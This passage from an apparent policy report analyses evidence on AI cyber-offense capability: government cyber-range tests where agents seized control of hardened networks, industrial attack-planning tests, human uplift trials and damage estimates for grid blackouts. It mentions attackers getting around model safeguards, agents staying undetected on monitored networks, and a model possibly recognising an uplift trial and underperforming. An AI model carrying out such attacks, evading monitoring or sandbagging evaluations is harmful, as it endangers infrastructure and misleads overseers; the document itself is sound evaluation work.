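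The table somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the two oldest models had only a tenth as many tokens as the newer ones. Models kept getting further as AISI gave them more tokens, and the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

Counting only complete attacks can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an agent has to get through 32 steps and can't retry any of them. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete about 3% of its attacks, but at 98% per step it will complete about 52%. Real agents can often retry, but a modest gain in reliability could still make a model that almost never finishes an attack start finishing them often.

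The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower network, so its failure to complete the range is weak evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Its improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes in ten attempts to six, is less certain because it could easily be luck.

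Anthropic improved Mythos Preview without releasing a new model, so a government's test of one version may soon be outdated. The ability to carry out complete attacks on weakly defended networks also spread quickly. By summer 2026, it was no longer limited to a few closed models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### Zero Energy

Security specialists designed AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, to resist attack. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers considered how attackers might get in and added protections such as separate computers for administrators and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity.

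AISI planted weaknesses in the earlier range, The Last Ones, to leave a way through, but it planted none in Zero Energy. An agent on Zero Energy had to find mistakes that the designers didn't know they had made, as an attacker on a real network would. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this as the purpose of the range.

The agents were told to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They had access to the network, but no passwords or internet connection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

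| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. It may still fail sometimes, but a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

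The headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. Building the range took five months, which some news reports mistook for the time people needed to do what the model did in five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how fast human attackers would be.

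AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer. It was also struck that the two Astra models succeeded by forming theories about how the protected systems worked, designing experiments to test those theories, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before. By contrast, CISA has said that the agents in recent real attacks used familiar tactics. If attackers get models like these, defenders can rely less on recognising familiar methods.

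The results also support OpenAI's assessment of the two models. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can, without human help, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy provides good evidence of the second ability but much less evidence about the first.

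Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, examined the first ability more directly in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by asking models to find zero-days in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. Both models did slightly better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, which suggests that human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. AISI's time horizons have the same weakness, since AI does badly on some tasks that people do quickly.

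Irregular's results also suggest that Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, exaggerates the difference between the models. In Irregular's tests of complete attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. AISI itself thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### The limits of the Zero Energy test

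AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public would not get the same help from GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring ability, because attackers have got around safeguards before, as they did in the Mexican campaign.

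The agents also had a head start, because a mistake in AISI's network setup let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. The test therefore shows that the models can move from a position inside a network to control of its most important systems, but not that they can get in from outside. Real attackers often get inside with a stolen password or a malicious email, which makes the head start less important. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

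Zero Energy had automatic protections, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. This is the most serious limit, because a security team could have disconnected a machine or cancelled a password at any time during a 15-hour attack.

When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the range also lacked patches released from September onwards. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature too, because it didn't work properly in the simulation. Many real networks, especially in hospitals and utilities, are further behind on patches, so these differences matter most to organisations that keep their systems up to date.

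The network was smaller and tidier than most, with no cloud services, employees or forgotten old machines. A larger network takes longer to explore, but forgotten machines and careless employees give an attacker more ways in. It's hard to say whether these differences made the attack easier or harder overall.

OpenAI's ties to AISI's commercial partner, SpecterOps, may have affected the results too. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) says that the company also helped build The Last Ones and works with OpenAI on security testing and training. Nothing suggests that OpenAI saw Zero Energy in advance, but its models may have practised on similar problems. AISI plans to test other developers' models, which should help show whether OpenAI's had an advantage.

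The agents might also have done better with more tokens, better supporting software or a person to guide them, so AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would require trials with people.

### Planning attacks on industrial systems

Zero Energy contained no industrial equipment. In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published tests of whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach particular objectives. They ran nearly 17,000 tests and asked for a complete attack plan in 2,520 of them.

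*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%.

If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so luck can't explain a gap between 32% and 90%. The gap may reflect a difference in ability, or some models may have refused because of their safeguards. Frenos didn't name the models, so other researchers can't repeat the tests or find out which explanation is right.

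These figures also cover only part of an attack. The models received information about their targets that a real attacker would first have to find or steal, and they planned attacks without carrying them out. A plan that looks sound can still fail if a valve sticks or an operator notices something odd. However, Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder, said that his team had used fairly simple supporting software and that better tools could have improved the results.

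The Frenos study is evidence that some models can combine facts about a site into a plan that specialists consider workable. Its 90% figure isn't the probability of damaging a plant, and Frenos has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. In the Monterrey water utility case, Claude identified a valuable industrial server but didn't get far enough to need such a plan.

### From a cyber range to a defended network

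Usually nobody responds to alarms on a cyber range, so an agent can set them off without being stopped. On a monitored network, every conspicuous action risks discovery. If each one has a 1% chance of alerting somebody, an agent that takes 100 of them has a 37% chance of staying unnoticed, and one that takes 300 has a 5% chance. A model that solves a range by trying everything could therefore do badly against a good security team.

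The available evidence suggests that AI agents were easy to notice in the first half of 2026. In March the NCSC thought their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June, agents could get past some automatic defences but left warning signs. They also struggled with long attacks, and their results varied widely between runs.

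Both findings predate the Astra models, which succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. That result suggests that the strongest models have become much more reliable, but it is unknown whether they have also become harder to detect. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts.

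Alerts protect a network only if somebody acts on them in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run would have overlapped with at least part of a working day, giving a staffed security team a reasonable chance to intervene. Its fastest run could have started after staff went home and finished before they came back. A small water company with nobody on duty at night may therefore be more like the undefended range than its security products suggest.

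Failed attempts also have no lasting consequences on a cyber range, because researchers can reset everything and start again. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. An attacker targeting one particular power company may not get five attempts, because the first failure could alert its staff, but a criminal who will accept any victim can move on to another company. Success rates from ranges are therefore a better guide to indiscriminate crime than to an attack on one well-defended target.

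Even a failed attack on industrial equipment can do harm. Some controllers react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so an agent might stop a pump while trying to learn what it does. A range that counts only completed attacks would record this as a failure, although customers could lose their water supply.

Tests with defenders would answer many of these questions. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends them, and AISI has said that it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The most useful tests would also record when defenders first noticed the agent and how much it had done by then. Stopping an attack after an hour would protect the research data if the agent needed 15 hours to reach it, but would be too late if the agent had already locked the owner out of a controller.

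## Trials of how much AI helps human attackers

To measure how much AI helps human attackers, researchers have to give people the same tasks with and without it. Tests of agents working alone can't measure this. A capable model may help very little if its users ask the wrong questions or don't trust its answers, and a model too weak to finish an attack may still help a beginner a great deal by getting them past the step where they were stuck.

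### Why researchers randomise

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled or enthusiastic ones might choose AI, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in other ways, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from AI.

Some problems can still distort the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that people in the control group can use commercial chatbots after hours, and that ordinary search engines increasingly include AI. If AI raises success by 20 percentage points, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits just as much, the trial will measure a gain of only 15 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers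 may update a model during a trial, so researchers should fix the version in advance.

### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people less skilled than expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants got AI, and the other half formed control groups without it. Participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

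The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, even with AI and eight hours. The easiest chain gave more informative results.

| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
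|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Most of the effects on completion and speed were not statistically significant. The speeds are also harder to interpret because they include only people who finished. Although AI access was assigned at random, the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

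Novices gained the most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but helped them less with later steps. In 2024, the NCSC had forecast a similar pattern for less-skilled attackers.

Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues turned the safety filters off. RAND's approach of leaving them on better shows what a beginner with an ordinary account can do, but it may understate the help available to someone who runs an open-weight model or knows how to get around refusals.

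### What "statistically insignificant" means here

A result is statistically insignificant if luck could fairly easily have produced a difference that large. It doesn't mean that AI made no difference. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For two groups, an approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates is

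(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀)

where p₁ and n₁ are the success rate and number of people with AI, and p₀ and n₀ are the same figures without it.

Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 38% of the first group and 20% of the second completed the easiest chain. The difference is 18 percentage points, as in the trial, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 37.5 points, so AI might have made no difference to these novices or helped them a great deal.

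With those success rates, researchers would need about 96 novices per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. To detect a rise from 60% to 65% among technical participants, they would need almost 1,500 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new claims, under which luck alone would produce a significant result only once in 200 trials. Meeting that standard would require about 160 novices per group.

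The trial is even weaker evidence that novices gain more than technical people. If novices and technical people were each split into groups of 40, the 13-point gap between their gains would have a margin of error of about 29 points. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe the evidence for larger uplift among novices as limited.

### Difficulty, motivation and old models

When nearly everyone fails a task, a trial can't measure differences between the groups. Researchers call this a floor effect, and it affected RAND's harder chains. Suppose that 0.5% of novices could complete a hard chain alone and 2.5% could with AI. That is a fivefold uplift, but a trial with 40 people in each group should produce about one success with AI and none without it, a difference that could easily be luck. Counting how far each person gets, as RAND did with its separate questions, recovers some of the lost information.

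Differences in motivation make the results harder to apply to real attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically change how well participants do. A volunteer may stop after a few frustrating hours, while a criminal who expects a ransom continues. If AI mainly kept volunteers from giving up, it would help a determined criminal less than the trial suggests. It would still help people with only a mild interest in hacking, who used to give up at the first obstacle. RAND advises security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

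The models' age is a more serious problem. In 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

The retest used newer models and ran them as agents that could use tools themselves, whereas the trial's participants had used chatbots. The results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from each change. One agent also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, so at least one result was easier to achieve than it would have been on a clean system.

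RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. No novices took part in the retest, but the conclusion is fairly safe because the person running the agent had so little to do. On the harder chains, a novice's chance of success would have risen from almost zero to near the agent's success rate. A repeat of the trial with current agents might mostly test whether novices can install the software.

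### Other comparisons of people with and without AI

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment that compared chatbots with search engines. People with different levels of technical experience used one or the other in cyber war games.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a larger study published by Meta, tested 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different one of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With AI, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. None of these differences was significant, and no novice completed every phase.

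Everyone in Meta's study worked without the model first, so novices may have done better in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first. Randomizing the order would have dealt with this problem. The study may also have missed a benefit from AI because some participants had meetings to get to, and some waited for the model to finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted complete output.

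Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, used a better design to study reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two challenges each, one of them with AI, chosen at random. With AI, novices' comprehension roughly doubled and matched that of experts. The experts gained little, and the AI's invented answers sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities.

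This study is the clearest evidence that AI can narrow a skill gap in security work. Reverse engineering also matters for industrial controllers, whose source code is usually secret. However, many of the "novices" had relevant training, such as a malware analysis course, and all participants had used AI for reverse engineering before. The study also measured whether people understood and solved prepared challenges, which is only part of a real attack.

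Competition results suggest that skilled people may gain more from AI than less-skilled people. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams did less well with it. But teams chose whether to use AI, so the elite teams that used it may have been better organised or more experienced with agents. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a later Hack The Box comparison, teams with AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges.

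Differences in how people use AI may explain why studies disagree about who benefits most. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a live contest, all of whom had an AI assistant. Experts gave it detailed technical context, while novices often repeated vague requests until an answer looked right. Some people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI still got competitive scores. A chatbot that explains basic ideas may help beginners most, while a team of agents may be more useful to experts who can direct it and notice its mistakes.

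Tang and colleagues had no control group, so they couldn't measure uplift. But they also ran agents alone on the same 17 new challenges. The best agent would have come second in the contest, at a cost of about $96. Most attackers in the contest would have done better to let the agent work alone. People's poor prompts often held the AI back more than its reasoning did.

There is even less evidence of this kind about how much AI helps defenders. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues have designed an experiment in which people patch vulnerabilities with and without AI, but have so far run only a small pilot (*Helpful or Harmful?*, 2026).

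### From uplift to safety thresholds

AI developers set thresholds at which a model requires stronger safeguards, and many of these thresholds refer to uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the lowest tier may give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. A model in the middle tier gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing limits on the scale of their attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The highest tier concerns what a model can do without human intervention.

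Neither definition sets a threshold for "material" or "substantial" help. If "substantial" meant doubling the success rate, my illustration would not show whether the help met that threshold.

With 40 novices in each group, the uplift factor would be 1.9, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4, so it might fall above or below the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' rules, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

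The choice of baseline matters as much as the number. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber tiers don't include a baseline date. If each new model makes attackers 1.5 times as successful as the previous one did, no single release will double their success, but after four releases they will be about five times as successful as they were at the start. A developer that compares each model only with the last one could miss this increase.

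A trial can show that a model has crossed a threshold if the whole confidence interval lies above it. Showing that a model is still safely below the threshold requires the whole interval to lie below it, which usually takes many participants, so a statistically insignificant result is not enough on its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns, in its discussion of biological risks, that a model may also recognise an uplift trial and underperform.

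The existing trials also don't match OpenAI's middle tier, which concerns small organisations that want to run more attacks. The trials tested individuals or contest teams on prepared challenges. A suitable trial might give small organisations several weeks and count how many protected networks they get into with and without AI.

Trials are also slow. RAND's trial took almost nine months from start to publication. AISI estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months, so it would have more than tripled in that time.

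In practice, OpenAI has relied on faster evidence. In August 2026, it concluded from internal tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, it decided in September that the model had reached that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Tests of the model alone make sense for this threshold because its definition leaves out human help, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a model gives "substantial" help to a small criminal group. The definitions may change, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising its rules.

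Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks. One such task in attacks on critical infrastructure is understanding what a plant's controllers do. RAND's trial didn't test this, so estimates of how much AI helps with it still depend largely on expert judgement.

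## Estimates of the total risk

A trial like RAND's measures how much AI improves a person's chance of success. The total risk also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage each success causes.

### Multiplying the factors

Researchers usually combine these numbers as

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

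Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 criminals each make ten attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. Now suppose that AI increases the number of attackers by half, lets each one make 30% more attempts, and raises the chance of success from 5% to 6%. The increases multiply:

1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.34

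The expected damage rises to $117 million, although no factor grew by more than half.

Multiplying the four factors also multiplies their errors. If the true value of each factor could be anywhere from half to double the best guess, the true damage could be between 1/16 and 16 times the estimate. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the plausible range would still run from about a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate.

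Multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage can give the wrong answer. Suppose that 90 amateurs each make one attempt with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and ten professionals each make one attempt with a 50% chance of causing $100 million. The expected damage is $509 million. Multiplying the 100 attempts by the average chance of success (14%) and the average damage per success ($10.9 million) gives only about $153 million, because the attackers who succeed most often also cause the most damage. It is therefore better to estimate different kinds of attack separately.

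Estimates of the damage from a single attack depend heavily on which costs researchers count. According to *Who Pays?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a data breach cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term. Equifax also paid $575–700 million in legal settlements and had to spend at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements. The total is more than eight times the short-term cost. One could reasonably leave out the improvements, since they also protect the company against later attacks.

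### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of attack. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. For each kind of attack, the paper first estimates the yearly damage without useful AI, using incident data and a review by a security specialist. It then estimates how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI.

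They used two sets of test tasks to connect these changes to what AI can do. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench is based on 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. The experts judged, for example, how many more criminals would attempt an attack if AI could solve a task of a certain difficulty. Unlike a trial, this method can be used for AI that doesn't exist yet, but the results depend on the experts' judgement because no data connect a test score to the number of criminals.

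Murray and colleagues considered two levels of AI capability. The lower level represents the best benchmark scores available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The higher level represents an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The table gives the results for the lower level.

| Attacker | Kind of attack | Expected damage with AI |
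|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing (deceptive emails) | Higher, with the largest relative increase |
| Lone professionals | Data theft | Higher |
| Lone professionals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Overloading websites | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| Criminal groups | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
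| State agencies, routine operations | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| State agencies, routine operations | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| State agencies, top-priority operations | Espionage | Lower |

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, and generally rose further with the more capable AI. The results don't show that AI consistently helps either the least or the most skilled attackers more. Amateur phishing had the largest increase, but there is especially little evidence for this estimate because neither set of tasks tests whether AI can deceive people.

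No single factor explained most of the increase across the models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor, partly because more attempts raise the risk of arrest and require more equipment. That finding may already be out of date, because CISA has since reported that agent frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organisations.

The infrastructure models involve attackers who enter an office network and cross into the operational technology (OT). For large sites, the estimates assumed that the AI of late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every task probably could. With the more capable AI, the estimated number of attackers targeting large sites grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites increased less.

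Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench challenge, so the lower level no longer describes the best AI. BountyBench is the more relevant test of the ability to write exploits, and solving all of Cybench doesn't imply solving all of BountyBench. The current risk may therefore lie between the two estimates, if the models are otherwise right.

The estimates are probably too high because the models leave out new defences and assume that safeguards stop nobody. In the earlier illustration, if only half of the attackers could get the AI and the others carried on as before, the damage would rise by a factor of 1.67 instead of 2.34.

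Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so even the estimates without AI are uncertain. The method also can't calculate a relative increase for an attack that nobody attempts today, because the starting risk is zero. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

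### Language models as experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, ransomware against small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their numbers. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, so repeating this for the other eight models would have taken a lot of time and money.

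For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked for implausible answers. The estimates of how much AI increases the risk to infrastructure therefore come from a language model, although people reviewed the starting figures.

Claude and human experts both made estimates for the small-company ransomware model, so the two can be compared directly. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if Claude's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each half as high as the experts', its total would be one-eighth as high. The experts did estimate much larger increases in total risk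 than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Claude might therefore have underestimated the risk in the other models too, but one comparison isn't enough to correct those estimates. Nobody knows the true answers, so the comparison can show only how closely Claude agrees with people. The people also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it.

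Five imaginary experts also provide much less independent evidence than five people do, since the same language model produces all their answers. Their estimates varied less than the humans' did, but this could be because they shared the same errors. Claude sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though it had been told that the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

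The two decreases in the table probably have a similar explanation. Claude thought that the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

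Suppose the most likely damage in the original estimate is $2 million, the range is $1 million to $27 million, and the average is $6 million. If Claude keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls by two-thirds, to $2 million, only because Claude left out the rare, very expensive attacks.

The decrease for espionage is therefore weak evidence that AI makes state spies less effective. Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the tactical work, suggests the opposite. Language models could still help check how changing an assumption affects a result, but they can't replace data about real attacks.

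### A $100 billion attack on the American grid

Another way to study the risk is to choose a level of damage and work out what an attacker would need to do to cause it. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, does this for $100 billion of economic damage. It estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week.

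That is 100 million people × 168 hours, or 16.8 billion person-hours without power. In Ukraine in 2015, about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, a total of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The American blackout would be about 12,400 times as large, which agrees with GovAI's figure of four orders of magnitude, or roughly 10,000 times.

The comparison is approximate because one customer may be a household of several people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports more than 200,000 "people" without power, but if each customer represented 2.5 people, the ratio would fall to about 5,000. It would rise if many customers regained power before the six hours ended. Either way, the scenario is thousands of times larger than the Ukrainian blackout.

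GovAI considers two broad ways an attacker could cause such a blackout. The attacker could physically damage important equipment, or could start a cascading blackout, in which failures spread across the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. Keeping the power off matters because a blackout of the same size that lasted only a day would cause one-seventh as many lost person-hours.

GovAI found no single technical skill whose absence would prevent either kind of attack. The main obstacle seems to be coordination, since the attacker would have to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. A developer therefore can't rule out the danger by showing that its model lacks one skill. Success on Zero Energy doesn't establish the danger either, because that test involved one simulated company with no industrial equipment.

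AI agents could make coordination easier by doing work that would otherwise need a large team. But each additional target gives defenders another chance to discover the operation. If an attacker has to stay hidden in 100 networks for a month and has a 2% chance of being discovered in each, the chance of staying hidden in all of them is about 13%. More agents would not solve this problem unless they were hard to detect.

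### The case for a lower threshold

GovAI concludes that developers should not use the $100 billion scenario to decide when to introduce costly safeguards specific to it. An AI that let fairly unskilled people carry out such an attack would probably create more serious dangers in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation gives them a strong reason not to, at least outside a war. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

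GovAI thinks that attacks causing $10 billion of damage would be much easier, and that this figure might be a more useful threshold. In the larger scenario, each person-hour without power costs about $6. At that rate, $10 billion would correspond to 10 million people losing power for a week, more than 1,000 times as many person-hours as in the Ukrainian blackout. This is only a rough guide, because the cost per hour probably changes with the length of a blackout.

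NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage without AI and without attacking a power grid. That makes $10 billion a more realistic level to plan for, but it also means that a damage threshold would need to specify which attackers the AI helps and how much more likely they are to succeed with it. Otherwise, a developer might restrict a model because of an attack that some states could already carry out. A lower threshold could also trigger costly safeguards earlier, which would be worthwhile only if they prevented enough harm.

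### Lloyd's blackout scenario

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge studied a similar blackout in *Business Blackout*. In their scenario, hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reported that this would cost the American economy an estimated $243 billion, and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

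The main version of Lloyd's scenario costs about $2,600 per person affected, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's scenario. The difference could come from the length of the blackout or from which losses each study includes. Lloyd's counted damaged equipment, electricity companies' lost revenue, other businesses' lost sales and disruption to supply chains. Its most extreme version costs over four times as much as its main one, so changing the assumptions about the blackout can affect the estimate more than switching between the two studies.

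Insurance would cover only a small part of the loss. Lloyd's estimated claims of $21.4 billion in the main version of the scenario, or about 9% of the economic cost, and $71.1 billion in the extreme version. Businesses, households and governments would bear most of the rest. The scenario also includes deaths as health and safety systems fail, and disruption to water supplies, ports and transport. A dollar total may not convey how serious these effects are.

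GovAI's and Lloyd's damage figures assume that the attack succeeds. Multiplying them by the yearly chance of a successful attack would make them comparable to Murray and colleagues' expected damage per year. For example, if that chance were 0.1%, Lloyd's main version would add $243 million a year to the expected damage.

Such an average can hide the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most to a government. A thousand attacks that each cost $1 million and a 1% chance of one attack costing $100 billion both have an expected cost of $1 billion, but only the second could leave 100 million people without power. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a given amount. That would be useful for infrastructure, but rare disasters are the hardest events to estimate.

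### The NCSC's judgements

The NCSC usually gives its judgements in words that British intelligence analysts use to mean particular ranges of probability. The table lists some of its judgements from May 2025, which cover the period to 2027.

| NCSC judgement | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI tools will give more states and other groups access to AI-enabled intrusion | Highly likely | 80–90% |
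| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

"Unlikely" could therefore mean a chance as high as one in three. The NCSC expected skilled people to remain involved in advanced attacks. The Astra models have since taken over a protected network without human help, but in a simulation where nobody was defending it. This casts some doubt on the forecast but doesn't disprove it. Google has described a real attack as fully automated, but whether that attack contradicts the forecast depends on what counts as "advanced" and which decisions people made.

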